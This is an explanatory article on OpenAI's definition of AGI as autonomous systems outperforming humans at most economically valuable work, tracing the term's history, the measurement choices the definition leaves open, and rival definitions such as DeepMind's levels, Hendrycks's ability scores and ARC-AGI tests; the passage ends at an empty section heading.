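# AGI defined by economically valuable work: meaning, evidence and consequences for society

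## Where does the economic definition of AGI come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one thing. People who use the term disagree about what would count as having built one. In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory and later the maker of ChatGPT, published its own definition in its Charter, a short statement of its principles. OpenAI wrote that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

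An economic definition of AGI is based on the share of paid human work that machines can do. OpenAI's, called "the Charter definition" here, is probably the best known. Under this definition, AGI arrives when machines that need little supervision can do most of the work that people do for pay, and do it better than those people. The machines don't have to work in a particular way, understand anything or be conscious. The definition also sets no condition on what happens afterwards, so machines could meet it before anyone had lost a job to them.

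### The term before OpenAI

The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a talk about future arms races. Gubrud was worried about what would happen to the military balance once factories and armies could run without people. The paper defined advanced AGI as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Gubrud also argued that such machines could multiply without a twenty-year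 education and, together with molecular manufacturing, would cause wage labour to "evaporate" as an organising principle of the world.

The earliest known use of the term tied it to work, but the people who made the term common had never heard of that use. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recounts that in about 2002 he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked its echo of the g factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. His account of the choice doesn't mention jobs or money. The editors wanted a contrast with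 narrow AI. The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else without extensive reprogramming.

Goertzel and Pennachin also considered the phrase "human-level intelligence" but rejected it. In their book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, they argued that people's abilities vary so much from one type of task to another that a "human level" is very hard to define. Their own phrase was also hard to define, so the field had a name for its goal but no agreed way to tell how close it was. Goertzel has conceded that no real system is ever totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter once collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

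### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the Turing test, a machine passes if a judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a person. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The proposal appeared in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, and Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage at length. Nilsson had earlier written about employment as a consequence of AI rather than a measure of it. *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984) asked whether thinking machines would reduce the need for human toil and so cause unemployment.

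Nilsson specified which jobs he meant by giving a sample from America's Job Bank, a public list of vacancies. It included computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, and marriage and family counsellor, but also dishwasher, home health aide and roofer's helper. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. His answer was to ask, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of them.

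The Charter definition clearly resembles Nilsson's, but OpenAI names no predecessor in the Charter, so any influence from Nilsson is a guess. OpenAI requires systems to do better work than humans, while Nilsson required only acceptable work. He also measured progress as a fraction that can rise gradually over decades, whereas OpenAI set a single threshold. Nilsson explicitly included manual jobs, and OpenAI didn't specify whether they count.

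OpenAI's definition also makes the ability to do paid work a criterion for AGI, whereas Nilsson treated it as a consequence of human-level AI. He claimed that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". It doesn't follow that machines able to do most paid tasks must have human-level intelligence, and Nilsson described how they might lack it. Engineers could automate jobs one by one, with a special-purpose system for each. Nilsson argued that they should instead build general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs by being taught, as people do.

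Some researchers who had used "AGI" to mean general thinking ability adopted Nilsson's yardstick well before OpenAI existed. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) reported the results of a 2009 workshop in Tennessee held to draw up a road map for the field. Goertzel was one of the twelve authors. They still aimed for the full breadth of human cognitive abilities, but wrote that human intelligence is so varied that a comprehensive and fine-grained measurement of AGI is practically impossible. They therefore adopted Nilsson's goal as a "pragmatic" one, the best they could agree on, with paid work standing in for an ability they could not measure directly.

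### What changes when the unit is paid work

Economically valuable work has real advantages as a stand-in for intelligence. A translation, a tax return or a repaired engine has a customer, usually a price, and somebody who already does the work for a living. An examiner can compare the machine's result with the professional's without a theory of intelligence. There is no need to choose among the seventy definitions or to decide whether the machine is conscious, a question Gubrud had also set aside. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* describes the change as a shift from asking whether a machine can think to asking whether it can hold down a job.

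One drawback of an economic definition is that it counts only work that people are paid to do. Sitting up with a sick parent doesn't count unless the family hires a nurse to do it. Since OpenAI's definition requires only "most" economically valuable work, a system could also qualify while failing at things any ten-year-old can do, provided few people earn a living by them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the Charter's wording for similar reasons. It argues that putting economic value first among the goals of AI research is contentious on both engineering and social grounds, because doing so reduces many scientific and social considerations to a purely economic metric. The paper objects to the definition as a goal, but the objection at least partly applies to its use as a measure too, because letting pay decide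 what counts is a value judgement, even if it looks practical.

OpenAI's Charter doesn't explain why it defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the reason has to be inferred. The founders had earlier used the term "human-level AI". In their December 2015 announcement, which the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes, they wrote that it was hard to fathom how much such AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. Society would feel these effects through the work AI did, because work produces nearly everything people buy and most households live on what they earn from it. Machines that outdid people at most paid work could make a society far richer while depriving many of its members of their usual income, though economists dispute how likely that loss of income is. On this reading, the definition marks the point at which sharing the benefits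 becomes urgent. Under the Charter's first principle, "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the good of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also tied other commitments to the approach of AGI, and such commitments work better when they refer to something outsiders could observe.

A less charitable reading is that the same words describe an extremely lucrative product, in a document whose drafters expected to need "substantial resources". The text does not rule out this reading.

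### OpenAI's second wording

OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. In a 2023 statement about preparing for AGI, it repeated its mission almost word for word but explained AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition does not mention paid work, but elsewhere in the statement OpenAI hoped that AGI would greatly boost the global economy, listed job displacement among the questions society would face, and argued for a gradual transition to give people and institutions time to adapt.

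AI could satisfy either wording without satisfying the other. A system that out-reasoned every human expert but could only answer questions would be generally smarter than humans. It would not be highly autonomous, because someone else would still have to do work such as running the payroll or repairing a boiler. A fleet of dependable systems, each trained for one family of jobs, might together cover most paid work but be unable to do anything else. On a natural reading, the fleet would satisfy the 2018 wording, though few people would call any one of its systems generally smarter than a human. The word "smarter" also brings back a difficulty that the economic definition had avoided, since somebody must now decide what being smart consists of.

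OpenAI's later statements have moved further from any fixed threshold for AGI. In 2023 the company described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that AGI no longer seemed like a moment in time. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission and added five principles without defining AGI. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) compared the new text with the Charter and described it as a de-emphasis on AGI. Six weeks later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan containing the line "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which TechRadar used as its headline. That line is in tension with defining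 success as outperforming people at most of their work, but it does not contradict that definition, because "most" is less than "everything" and a company can build a machine able to do a job without wanting it to be used for that job.

### One bookkeeper, several meanings of "work"

We need a few terms to explain this last distinction, between what a machine could do and what happens to the job. The examples are about a bookkeeper for small firms.

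A task is one piece of work with a result. A bookkeeper's tasks include entering supplier invoices, matching the bank statement against the ledger, preparing the sales-tax return, calling a customer who has not paid, and telling an owner that the business cannot afford a second van. An occupation is the whole bundle of tasks that one worker does for pay. According to MIT Sloan, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson counts 26 distinct tasks in a radiologist's work. Machine learning is well suited to reading medical images but much less suited to explaining the findings to a patient. Brynjolfsson therefore expected automation to reshape occupations rather than eliminate them. His forecast rests on data from 2018, and machines can do much more now, but an occupation is still a bundle of different tasks.

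Capability is what a system can do when someone tries it. An AI system that can turn last year's bank statements and invoices into a ledger as accurate as a bookkeeper's is capable of that task. Adoption is what people and firms use the system for. The bookkeeper's clients may not switch because they keep loose paper receipts, don't trust the software, or haven't got round to it. People can also adopt a technology before it matches human ability. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did within it, so tests of human-level ability may be a poor measure of its usefulness. For example, if a shop's till sends every sale straight to the ledger, nobody has to type the sales in, so the shop doesn't need a machine that can type as well as a bookkeeper.

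Automation means that technology does the work without the worker, while augmentation means that it makes the worker more productive. José Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, similarly distinguishes "externalisation", where a person hands a task over to a machine, from "AI extenders" such as the navigation app on a phone, where the person still steers and decides. For example, accounting software automates a task if it reconciles the accounts overnight with nobody checking, but augments the bookkeeper if it flags odd payments for the bookkeeper to sort out.

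Which word applies can depend on whether one looks at the task or the occupation. Suppose that entering and reconciling take up 24 hours of the bookkeeper's 40-hour week, and that software takes over both tasks completely. It has automated 60 per cent of the hours but not the occupation, because the other 16 hours still need a person. Each client now takes two-fifths of the time, so one bookkeeper can serve two and a half times as many. The effect on bookkeepers then depends on how much bookkeeping people want to buy. If lower prices increase the number of clients by the same proportion, every bookkeeper stays busy and gets more done. If they attract no new clients, two bookkeepers can do what five did before.

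These terms let us separate three questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether anyone has built systems that meet the Charter definition. This is a question about capability, and the evidence comes from testing machines against people on real work. The second is whether meeting the definition would change society quickly. That depends as much on adoption as on capability, and also on whether firms automate or augment work and which tasks stay with people. A system might pass every test of bookkeeping and still take years to reach most of the offices where bookkeepers work. The third is whether a laboratory should aim to meet the definition. Test scores and growth forecasts cannot settle this alone, because the answer depends on what AI is for. Someone could consistently believe that OpenAI will hit its target soon, with enormous effects, and think it a bad target for that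 very reason.

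## What would a system have to do to meet the economic definition?

Nobody can test a system against the Charter's eleven-word definition without first making several choices that OpenAI left open. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left them open again in September 2026, when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he let users decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

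The economic definition does not make clear which tasks qualify or what "most" means, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists more gaps: where one occupation ends and another begins, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, what the work may cost and how long it may take. The same machine can pass or fail depending on how a tester fills these gaps.

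### How much help may an autonomous system have?

No worker is completely autonomous. A bookkeeper takes instructions from clients, asks them about odd payments, and may have an accountant look over the year-end figures. If "highly autonomous" ruled all of this out, most employees would fail too. A fairer standard would allow the system as much instruction and review as a competent person in the same job gets, and treat any need for more as a lack of autonomy. The Charter doesn't include this standard or any other, though. Aguilera Briones complains that OpenAI mentions autonomy without stating a condition anyone could verify.

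Checking is easier to overlook than steering because it happens after the AI seems to have finished. Suppose a bookkeeper takes ten hours to prepare a set of accounts. An AI produces the same accounts in a few minutes, but someone then needs four hours to check that they are right. The AI has saved six hours, but the job still takes 40% as much human time as before.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the effort of checking AI work will matter more as systems take on bigger jobs. The first widely adopted uses were chat, images and short bursts of code, where a person can check the result in seconds. As tasks get longer and the stakes rise, people's capacity to check becomes scarce. The paper describes a "measurability gap" between what AI agents can do on their own and what people can feasibly verify. If that is right, a system could do excellent work and still not be autonomous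 in practice, because nobody would risk using its work unchecked. Tests of autonomy should therefore record the hours people spend checking as well as the quality of the result.

### Better in what way?

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed, cost or reliability. An AI that prepares slightly better tax returns than an accountant, but costs five times the accountant's fee to run, outperforms the accountant only on quality, and hardly anyone would buy its returns. Surveys of AI researchers resolve this ambiguity with questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which Aguilera Briones describes as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. OpenAI's wording doesn't mention cost. Including it seems reasonable in a definition about economic value, but then a system could fail to meet the definition one year and meet it the next only because computing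 had become cheaper.

Strictly, a system that only matches people doesn't meet OpenAI's Charter definition, which requires it to outperform them. Sarma and colleagues use a looser definition, "at or above human level", which they describe as similar to the Charter's. A machine that kept books exactly as well as a professional would meet their definition but, on quality alone, not OpenAI's. The difference mostly disappears once cost counts, because a machine that matches the bookkeeper for a tenth of the fee is already doing better.

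Reliability is easy to underrate because a system that rarely fails at a single step can still often fail at the whole job. Suppose closing a month's accounts takes ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so roughly four sets of accounts in ten would contain a mistake. To get the whole job right 95% of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

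This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. A system that catches and repairs half of its own errors is effectively 97.5% reliable at each step, and completes all ten steps correctly about 78% of the time. People also make many mistakes and correct them, for example when they notice that a ledger doesn't balance. Testing systems on whole jobs is therefore safer than multiplying their scores for separate steps. An unreliable system also brings back the cost of checking, because if the client can't tell which four of the ten sets of accounts are wrong, somebody has to go through them all.

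The tester also has to choose a pass mark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, notes that requiring 80% success instead of 50% shifts the trend but keeps its slope, so models improve just as fast but reach any given task length later. In the speaker's extrapolation, models reached tasks that take a full day about a year later under the stricter standard. Even 80% would be far too low for many jobs, including payroll, where it would mean getting one payslip in five wrong.

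### Better than whom?

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) observes that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average of everybody. The last two are poor standards for skilled work. Most adults can't draft a patent application at all, so a program that drafted them badly would outperform most adults. An employer would compare the program with whoever would otherwise do the job, usually a typical member of the profession.

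Forecasters have used both this standard and a tougher one. Sarma and colleagues quote a survey definition that requires machines to be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They contrast it with "top human-expert dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap may be wide in fields such as surgery or mathematics, where the best people do things that a typical colleague can't, but it probably matters less in proofreading.

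The Charter definition requires more breadth than any person has. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares machines with a single well-educated person and explicitly not with the combined skills of all such people. The paper calls its target "human-level" AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, which is OpenAI's target. The US wage data behind *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, cover 831 occupations, and nobody could do most of those to a professional standard. A machine with all the mental abilities of a bright graduate could therefore fail the Charter definition, just as the graduate could not do the work of an anaesthetist or a tax lawyer.

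### Most of what?

Imagine an economy of 100 workers. Forty of them do desk work for $90,000 a year each, and the other sixty do hands-on work, such as cooking, nursing and building, for $50,000. A company builds an AI that outperforms people at all of the desk work and none of the hands-on work.

The AI fails if we count jobs, because it covers only 40% of them, but it passes if we count wages. Desk workers earn $3.6 million in total and hands-on workers earn $3 million, so desk work accounts for 54.5% of wages. Counting hours gives the same result as counting jobs if everyone works the same number of hours. Counting tasks could give almost any result, because whoever writes the list can enter "prepare the accounts" as one task or split it into twelve.

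Wages fit the phrase "economically valuable" best, because pay roughly measures what the work is worth to a buyer. Ben Mann, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, also weights jobs by money. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it performs a job and an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once agents could pass the test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. Under this weighting, a lawyer on $500,000 counts for as much as ten care workers on $50,000 each, and whether that is the right idea of value is a separate dispute.

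The real American economy resembles the example, but with less desk work. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) classified every US occupation by whether people could do it entirely from home. It found that 37% of jobs qualified and that they paid 46% of all wages. Dingel and Neiman regard the 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. An AI that took over all of those jobs and no others would not be doing "most" of the work, whether measured by jobs or by wages.

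A system might do better if the tester counted parts of jobs, because even mostly physical jobs include some paperwork, such as nurses' notes and builders' invoices. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* used 2024 estimates of how much of each job AI could do with little oversight. AI could do all of the work in only about 1% of jobs, but between 90% and 99% of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment. A tester who counts only complete jobs therefore gets 1%, while one who counts portions gets more than 22% from that quarter alone. The estimates are too old to show what AI can do now, but the two counts will differ in this way whenever systems can do nearly all of many jobs and all of very few. To find the share of economic activity that AI could do, Penn Wharton's economists weight each job by its earnings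 and by the portion AI could do.

### Does physical work count?

On a plain reading, the definition in OpenAI's Charter includes physical work. People pay plumbers, so plumbing is economically valuable, and the Charter makes no exception for work done by hand. Brockman has described AGI more narrowly. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he expected AGI within a couple of years and explained it as AI that could do almost any intellectual task for which a person uses a computer.

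Brockman's description excludes the sixty hands-on workers in the 100-worker economy, so the AI covers 100% of the remaining work. When all 100 workers are included, the same AI covers 40% of the work measured by jobs and 54.5% measured by wages. Excluding physical work therefore raises the share much more than switching from jobs to wages does.

*A Definition of AGI* excludes physical abilities such as motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That makes sense for a definition of intelligence, but it is a weak reason to narrow an economic one. A customer with a burst pipe is paying for the repair, and a machine that can only explain how to do it hasn't done the job. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions limited to "cognitive tasks" for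 excluding physical ones such as locomotion, and OpenAI's wording for covering only tasks that have economic value.

The more practical reason is that desk work is much easier to test, since a machine and a professional can start from the same files. GDPval tests desk work from nine large sectors of the US economy. Within each sector, it selects the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, which gives 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. It counts an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, so a machine that did all the digital tasks could still leave up to 40% of an occupation's tasks undone.

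Unpaid care raises a similar problem, because "economically valuable" work could include it. Suppose the example economy also contains twenty people who care for relatives full-time, and a statistician values their work at $50,000 each. The total rises to $7.6 million, the desk work falls to 47.4% of it, and the AI now fails by value as well as by number of jobs. In practice, testers count paid work, which already has a price.

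### What happens when the machines make work cheap?

Suppose that firms in the example economy now start using the AI, that competition pushes the price of desk work down by 90%, and that people buy the same amount as before. Spending on desk work falls from $3.6 million to $360,000, while spending on hands-on work stays at $3 million. Desk work is now only 10.7% of the total, so an AI that passed by value last year fails this year, although it can do everything it could do before. For desk work to be worth more than half of the total again, people would have to buy over eight times as much of it at the new price. Economists use growth models to study whether people would buy that much more, and whether hands-on work would then hold back growth.

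Whether AI meets the definition can depend on whether valuable work is measured before or after the economy adjusts to automation. An engineer who builds AI systems illustrated this with farming in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025), on the forum LessWrong. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and far fewer do now. ParrotRobot argued that it would make no sense to say farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because farming is now such a small part of the economy. ParrotRobot therefore preferred to measure after the economy has adjusted. AI would qualify only if it could still do more than half of the valuable work at that point, when wages would make up far less than half of national income.

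A commenter called robo disagreed, and imagined someone in 1800 telephoning the year 2025 to ask what share of the economy consists of farm machinery and the farming that depends on it. The share is tiny, and so is the share for top hats, so the caller concludes that neither will matter much to humanity. Robo wanted to use the values of today's economy, and worried about a future in which AI does remote work for almost nothing while manual work by humans is still valuable. The example economy is in that position. ParrotRobot replied that people living in it wouldn't say AGI had arrived, since AI still couldn't do most of what they did all day. Using today's values would also allow fifty years of ordinary software development to add up to "AGI" without anyone noticing an arrival.

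For testing, robo's position is stronger. ParrotRobot's measure may more accurately describe what people will still be needed for, but nobody can apply it until the economy has adjusted, and a system could stop counting as AGI just because it got cheaper.

The usual fix is to choose a base year. The tester lists the jobs of, say, 2025, with the number of people in each and what they earned, and calculates what share of that fixed total machines can now do. The AI in the example then stays at 54.5% however cheap desk work becomes. Statistical offices do something similar when they track prices with a fixed basket of goods.

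The base-year test leaves out any work that people take up later. Suppose that all forty desk workers move into jobs that nobody had in 2025, at the same $90,000, and that the AI can't do those jobs. The base-year test still gives 54.5%, but at current prices the AI is doing only about 5% of the economy's work. New work can also go unnoticed under an old job title, as it would if a bookkeeper in 2035 spent most of the week checking an AI's ledgers. Passing the test therefore shows that machines can do most of the work people did for a living in 2025, but not how much other work people have found since. The test also takes no account of speed, so ParrotRobot's fifty years of gradual software would still pass, and anyone who thinks that AGI should arrive quickly has to add a deadline.

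### Readings that someone could test

Forecasters and evaluators have made these choices differently. Three of their interpretations are precise enough to test once the tester fills in a few missing details.

1. **The whole economy.** List every paid occupation of 2025, physical ones included, and weight each by the total wages it paid that year. The systems pass if they can do better work than a typical professional, at no greater cost and with no more supervision, in occupations that earned more than half of the total. This is the closest to OpenAI's wording. A stricter version, which Aguilera Briones describes as common in forecasting and research on risk, requires machines to be able to fill more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. A role counts if machines could fill it, even if no employer has let them, though Aguilera Briones adds that this is hard to establish without trying them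 in real workplaces.

2. **Non-physical work at expert level.** METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on definitions and possible impacts, uses the term for AI that takes over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and does it to an expert's standard, even when a complicated project runs for months. A tester could set the vast majority at 90% by wages. The systems would get a brief at the start of each project and a review at the end, and their work would have to be as good as an expert's.

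3. **Remote jobs.** In *AI Timelines*, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time, which was 2023. The tester needs a list of those jobs and has to show that a system could take over at least 99 in every 100. The three forecasters had the same threshold in front of them, and their median estimates were still 4, 13 and 40 years.

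The AI in the 100-worker economy, which beats people at all desk work, would pass the second and third tests. It would pass the first if the threshold were half of wages, but fail if it were 90%. In the United States, the same kind of AI might not reach even half. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, the jobs that people can do entirely from home pay less than half of the country's wages. To reach half, an AI that took over all of those jobs would also have to do enough of the desk work in other jobs, or some manual work.

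## How do other definitions of AGI differ?

Most rival definitions of AGI don't measure paid work. Some compare a machine's skill at thinking tasks with that of skilled people. Others require the mental abilities of an educated adult, or the ability to learn new skills as quickly as a person does. The choice of definition matters a great deal when the subject is whether AGI has arrived. Brockman raised that subject in September 2026 when he welcomed people to "the AGI era", though *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that the phrase stopped short of an official declaration.

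### A grid instead of a finish line

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed replacing the single threshold with a grid. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well).

An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median adult who has the skill. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of those adults, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. A "Superhuman" system beats everyone. For the percentiles, a program that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in it. The grid's two columns are narrow and general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso.

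Morris and colleagues rate a general system by its performance on most cognitive tasks, not by its best results. In September 2023, they judged ChatGPT and its competitors Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level they thought matched most earlier definitions of AGI and might set off rapid social change.

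"Levels of AGI" matches the threshold in OpenAI's Charter with Virtuoso AGI, two levels above Competent AGI. This seems too strict if the machine only has to beat a typical member of each profession. A typical member is near the 50th percentile, so on that reading the Charter's standard is closer to Competent.

In the DeepMind framework, autonomy has its own scale and does not affect a system's level. A system with Virtuoso-level knowledge of law would keep its rating whether lawyers asked it one question at a time or let it run a whole case. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be autonomous. Physical skills don't affect a system's level in the DeepMind framework either, although Morris and colleagues count them as extra generality. The framework does require systems to be able to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help.

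Two columns for breadth are too few, because a system that handles most office tasks and one that handles nearly every mental task both count as "general". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five grades of generality instead. These grades depend on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI agents.

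### Had AGI already arrived in 2023?

The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models, including GPT-4 and Claude, were already AGI. In their view, generality is what matters, and these models were general because they could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples or none.

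Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but replied that it requires a minimum standard of performance. For them, a model that can attempt mathematics and programming but often gets them wrong is not yet general enough. The two sides mostly agreed about what the models could do but disagreed about whether attempting a task badly should count.

An older definition leads to another objection. Goertzel and Pennachin's book, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), described AGI as having some self-understanding and control of itself, and as learning to solve problems unknown when it was built. A chatbot that waits for a question and forgets everything when the conversation ends fits this description poorly, even if it can talk about any subject. Both objections were stronger in 2023 than they are now, because models have become much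 more reliable and can work for long stretches without help.

### Matching an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and quality of a well-educated adult's thinking. The researchers based that range on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological model drawn from more than a century of human test results. The model divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. The researchers adapted tests designed for people to score AI on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

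| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores date from October 2025, so they are no guide to the best systems of late 2026, but they do show what the definition is sensitive to. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new memories. That ability includes remembering a story or applying a correction in later conversations without a reminder. Giving all ten abilities equal weight is debatable, but it affects only the total. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90 and still not be AGI under this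 definition.

An employer might not care about that zero. A bookkeeper who forgot every client overnight would struggle to do the job, but software with the same problem could keep notes in a file and read them each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately because a system can complete broader tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. Under an economic test, the software could rely on its notes and still pass if the accounts were correct.

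The tests also may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Aguilera Briones points out that their long record with people doesn't settle this. Repeating a list of digits, for example, tests a person's working memory, but a language model usually has the list in the text it is processing.

Google DeepMind has since moved in a similar direction. Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, propose testing ten mental faculties, some of which Hendrycks and colleagues don't list separately, such as attention and social understanding. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, then report the percentage of adults the system beats on each faculty. This is an easier comparison than the one in *Levels of AGI*, which compares a system only with people who have the relevant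 skill. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and give no scores for real ones. They say several faculties, including learning, still lack good tests.

### Learning something new

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills at tasks it wasn't prepared for. He doesn't think performance is the right thing to measure. A program trained on millions of tax returns may prepare them perfectly, but that is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on Chollet's idea, defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, and learn it just as efficiently.

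ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series, is a collection of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize first gave the games to about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it. An AI that needs fewer moves has learned the game from less experience.

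*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading system scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In a run with the second set-up, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

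The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% raises the question of what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues compare it to asking whether a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. ARC Prize reports both scores. The gap had not closed by the end of the year. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. In the standard set-up, however, Fable led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra had 70.3%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

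ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that success on the test was impressive but not proof, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize plans a fourth test, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

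The foundation announced this position in advance, so it would be unfair to accuse it of moving the goalposts. But its definition seems impossible to pass, because no finite set of games can cover "any skill a human can" acquire. Even a perfect score can't show that a system is AGI, though a low score can show that it isn't. Morris and colleagues noticed the same problem with five tests that Marcus had proposed, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. The economic definition is easier to pass in this respect, because a tester can draw up a finite list of occupations and test a system on all of them.

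### Every task or every occupation?

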